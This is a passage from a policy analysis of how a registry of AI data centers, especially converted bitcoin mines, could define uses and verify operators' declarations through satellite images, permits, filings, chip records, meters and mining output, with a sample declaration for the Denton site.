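The declaration would also need to define training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from those that score well, so much of the computing looks like inference. Without a definition, one honest company could call this work training and another could call it inference. Commerce's draft in the Federal Register defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Producing the answers would probably count under that definition.

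### When the use changes

A registry could set different reporting rules for slow and fast changes. Replacing mining machines with AI servers takes months, so a 30-day deadline for updates, like the one in the Texas mining registry, would be quick enough. The balance between training and inference may shift every hour, so a quarterly total is more practical for that.

A company might have to update its entry when 5 MW of IT power moves from one use to another, when the chips get a new owner or main user, or when a new link joins two halls. The duty to update should not depend on the site's total megawatts, since a conversion may leave them unchanged. Numerical triggers would avoid the vagueness that led PUCT to reject a "material change" test in the mining rule.

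Annual reports would be too slow for a site like Denton, where half of the AI capacity opened between March and July 2026, according to Epoch AI's timeline. Commerce proposed quarterly notices that would also cover plans for the next six months. A notice due on January 15, 2026, would have included plans up to July 15, including all of that expansion.

### What satellite images and permits can check

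Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort to measure AI data centers from outside, and a registry could use the same method to check declarations. Its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases. They then check satellite images for cooling equipment around the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup generators, and a substation. According to Epoch AI, this combination distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

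Distinguishing an AI data center from a mine is less certain. A large mine also has a substation, and a liquid-cooled mine also needs outdoor equipment to release its heat. Generators are a better clue because most mines have none, but some AI training sites have few. At a converted mine, the most useful evidence is probably a series of images showing new cooling equipment and generators appearing beside old mining buildings.

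Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch AI buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. It estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

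IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI multiplies the IT power by an assumed power usage effectiveness (PUE) to estimate the power of the whole facility.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

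Most sites offer no such confirmation. Epoch AI says that, based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. The model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, but Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit those estimates, so this range may overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI's judgment that 80% of its IT power estimates are correct to within a factor of 1.4 is a safer guide.

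Larger errors happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW for one building, which was unrealistic for its size. The units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. An inspector repeating the work would have to develop some of the rules.

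A regulator could combine several estimates of a site's power and treat the operator's declaration as one more. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. These estimates would support a declaration of 150 MW per building, but the operator would need to explain a declaration of 75 MW.

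Permits supply some of those estimates. Data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, which list the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI finds this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Building permits give planned dates and sometimes layouts. But companies can change their plans, and some local governments don't put permits online.

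Images and permits are therefore best for checking a building's size and date. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether it is running. None of this evidence shows who rents the chips or what they compute. Small conversions may also go unnoticed, because Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and says it may miss many below 100 MW. HIVE's 32 MW mine in Sweden and Bitfarms' 18 MW site in Washington are both well below that.

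### Company filings and chip records

Company filings are good evidence of leases, tenants and billable power, partly because listed companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. According to Epoch AI, the data-center developer Crusoe went further in its 2024 impact report, giving both the power capacity and the number of GPUs at Abilene.

Companies choose much of what they disclose. Hut 8 announced a lease for about 200 MW without naming the tenant or the site, and private companies may publish nothing. A regulator could not always check filings against outside estimates, because some depend on what the company has said. Epoch AI's figure for Denton, for example, rests partly on Core Scientific's statements.

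Chip sales records can help check another part of the form, the number of chips declared. If a company bought 200,000 accelerators and declared only 120,000 across all its sites, it would have to account for the other 80,000, which might be in storage, already sold, or at an undeclared site. Sales records can reveal such a gap, but they don't show which building the chips are in. It is also uncertain when the chips start work. Epoch AI assumes that they do so about three months after their sale.

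Nvidia is developing a partial check on where chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes a plan to use software called Fleet Intelligence for this at companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs. Nvidia has given no starting date. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That could show that chips declared at Denton were really at Pecos, hundreds of miles away, but it could not distinguish two campuses in the same city.

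For the exact number of chips, somebody would have to visit the site and count racks, or compare serial numbers with the tenant's inventory.

### Meters, recorders and mining output

A meter on each hall would show how a mixed campus divides its electricity. Hosts may already have such meters to charge tenants for power. The operator controls these meters, but the utility's meter at the edge of the site limits what the operator can hide. If the utility records 200 MW, the hall meters plus losses must add up to 200 MW. An operator that underreported its AI load by 50 MW would have to attribute that 50 MW to another use, and at a former mine the natural choice is mining.

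Mining output could expose that false entry, because real mining earns bitcoin. The network creates about 450 new coins a day, and each miner's expected share equals its share of the network's hash rate. As an illustration, take a network that makes 1,000 × 10^18 attempts per second, and a mine whose machines use 20 joules per 10^12 attempts. With 100 MW of machines running all month:

- Hash rate: 100,000,000 W ÷ 20 J × 10^12 = 5 × 10^18 attempts per second
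- Share of the network: 0.5%
- Expected income: 450 × 0.5% × 30 days ≈ 68 bitcoin, plus transaction fees

If half of the declared mining load were really AI, the mine would earn about 34 bitcoin. The regulator would need to know the machine models, because 100 MW would earn about 45 bitcoin with old machines at 30 joules per terahash and about 90 with new ones at 15. It should also calculate the expected earnings from metered electricity rather than the mine's capacity, since miners switch off when power is expensive.

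Most miners join pools, which combine their attempts and pay each miner for the work it can prove. A pool's records are therefore better evidence of mining than the company's bitcoin holdings, which it could have bought. But pools pay by account, and a company with several mines could direct the output of one to another's account, so the regulator would have to check all of its mines together.

Fast power recorders can support a claim of training but can't disprove one, because operators can smooth out the power swings that training causes. Weeks of regular swings at a site that declared only inference would need an explanation, though faulty electrical equipment can also cause them.

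These checks are based on how metering and mining work, not on a trial at a converted site. They would be strongest together, because a false declaration would then have to match the utility's meter readings, the pool's records and the satellite images.

### Existing and proposed schemes

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal came closest to a register of AI clusters. It would have applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,500 H100-equivalents. At Denton's ratio, a cluster that size needs about 52 MW of IT power, so the proposal would have covered AI sites of roughly the same size as the grid registers with a 50 MW threshold.

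The executive order behind the proposal required companies to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The draft rule left the detailed questions for later but listed four topics they must address, all about AI models and none about mining, power or meters. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

Commerce hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the rule's status since then is unclear. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as not finalized that November. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows it still at the "final rule" stage of an agenda published that year. A summary of the 2026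 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg doesn't list it as pending or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission is weak evidence that Commerce dropped the proposal.

The European Union already has a broader scheme in force, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report each year. They must report their owner and operator, location, starting date, total IT power, electricity use and measures of server capacity. The form doesn't divide IT power between AI and other uses or ask for accelerator counts, and the EU publishes totals without naming sites. *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*, a post on the technology blog devtake, estimates that the United States is about two years behind the EU on enforcement and notes that Germany has added its own requirements.

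On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year and is taking comments until January 26, 2027. The notice mentions energy use and "physical and operational characteristics" but doesn't list the questions. According to the EIA, its voluntary pilot studies earlier in the year asked about server metrics and cooling, so the final form could include questions about chips.

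The notice also doesn't specify whether companies must respond. Senators who wrote to the agency believe it can require them to. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, cites a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

The planned definition covers buildings, or clearly separated areas, that house servers, storage and network equipment. It also treats a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as a reporting site, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It is unclear from this wording whether a bitcoin mine counts. If mines are excluded, a site could enter the survey for the first time when it converts, and its first appearance would at least mark the change.

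According to the same report, Congress also passed an affordability and jobs bill on December 1 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, a survey that utilities already complete. Data from utilities would be useful because it doesn't depend on the operator's own account. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a separate bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer that would make AI data centers above 50 MW report their environmental footprint every year.

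The table lists which of the eight fields each scheme contains, at least in part.

| Scheme | Sites covered | Fields | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal | Clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Total computing power, company that holds the cluster, large training runs, quarterly updates; links only as part of the threshold | Not finalized |
| EU reporting | 500 kW of IT power or more | Total IT power, owner and operator, starting date, yearly updates | In force |
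| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power or more | Electricity use, yearly updates; other questions not yet listed | Proposed |
| Barragán–Beyer bill | AI data centers above 50 MW | Yearly updates on environmental footprint | Proposed |
| PJM registry | New customers of 50 MW or more | Location and own power supply | FERC has approved it, according to 商傳媒 |
| Texas mining registry | Interruptible mines above 75 MW | Grid identifier, property owner and host, updates within 30 days | In force |
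| ERCOT demand-response list | Customers that offer to cut their demand | One label for AI, cloud or mining | In force, confidential |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Clusters of 16 or more H100s | Existence of each cluster, for comparison with chip records | Proposed |
| ARI's proposal to Congress | Not limited to converted mines | Separate reporting of training and inference | Proposed |

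None of the schemes collects separate megawatt figures for mining and AI, although that would be the simplest way to follow a conversion. An official could get some of this information by combining data from several schemes, but their thresholds and definitions differ, and some of the data is secret.

### Secrecy and cost

Companies will object that chip counts, customers and training schedules are valuable to competitors. Utility Dive reports that the Texas Blockchain Council made a similar complaint when it sued over the EIA's mining survey in 2024. After the EIA withdrew the survey, it had only a preliminary estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity.

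The objection is weaker for some fields than others. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of power, chip types and opening dates for large sites, so a public register of those facts would reveal little more to competitors. The exact chip count, the main user and the largest training job are more sensitive, and the register could show them only to regulators. The Commerce Department promised to treat all answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law it used to collect them.

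However, too much secrecy would keep regulators from checking declarations. The EIA would publish only totals from its new survey, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law generally allows the answers to be used only for statistics, so another regulator couldn't use them to check one site's declaration. A registry meant for verification would need different legal terms from the start.

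Cost matters most for small miners, who would pay to report that they have no AI. According to Voltgrid News, the EIA expects each response to its survey to take about 8.7 hours and cost about $830. A 1 MW mine that ran all year at $50 per megawatt-hour would pay about $438,000 for electricity, so the form would add roughly 0.2% to that bill. Separate meters, recorders and inspections would cost much more.

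To limit the burden, a mine's operator could file a short form declaring the site's IT power and meters, stating that it has no accelerators, and promising to report any change. The registry could reserve the longer form and the expensive checks for sites with AI chips and for the largest mines. Commerce's proposal would not have required bitcoin miners to report. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, with a combined burden of 5,000 hours a year. But if a registry leaves out mines, it will have no entry to update when one starts to convert.

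### A declaration for Denton

Public sources can fill in a surprising amount of the form for Denton. "Blank" means that the sources give no usable value.

| Field | Public value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT power for AI | 262 MW, July 2026 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| IT power for mining | Blank | |
| IT power for conventional computing | Blank | |
| Accelerator type | Nvidia B200 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
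| Accelerator count | Blank | |
| Buildings 1–3 | All running by March 2, 2026, with 90 MW | Earnings call |
| Buildings 4–7 | All running by July 3, 2026 | Satellite images and earnings call |
| Building 8 | Planned for May 31, 2027 | Texas building filing |
| Links between halls | Blank | |
| Host | Core Scientific | Company announcements |
| Tenant and chip owner | CoreWeave | Company announcements |
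| Main user | OpenAI (likely) | Press report |
| Meters and grid identifiers | Blank | |
| Use over the past quarter | Blank | |
| Last update | August 24, 2026 | Epoch AI's entry |

Each building's date is when someone reported or observed it running, so the host may have energized it weeks or months earlier. The first 8 MW of AI capacity started by the end of May 2025, but the public timeline doesn't list the building.

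The mining figure is probably at or near zero, because Core Scientific planned to convert the whole site. No public source confirms that the last mining machines are gone, but the host could state in one line whether they are.

The number of accelerators can be calculated from Epoch AI's estimate of the site's total computing capacity, but that estimate appears to come from the site's power. The estimate is 5.00 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second, and a B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10^15, which gives about 111,000 chips. Entering that number in the form's accelerator field would probably just restate the power figure in different units, while making it look like a second piece of evidence.

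The blank for links matters most under a rule like Commerce's. If fast links join all seven buildings, Denton has one cluster about five times the proposed threshold of 50,500 H100-equivalents. If they don't, each building counts separately. Buildings 1–3 share 90 MW, enough for about 29,000 H100-equivalents each if the power is spread evenly. On the same assumption, the other four share about 172 MW, enough for about 41,500 each. All seven would be below the threshold, so CoreWeave would have no cluster at Denton to report.
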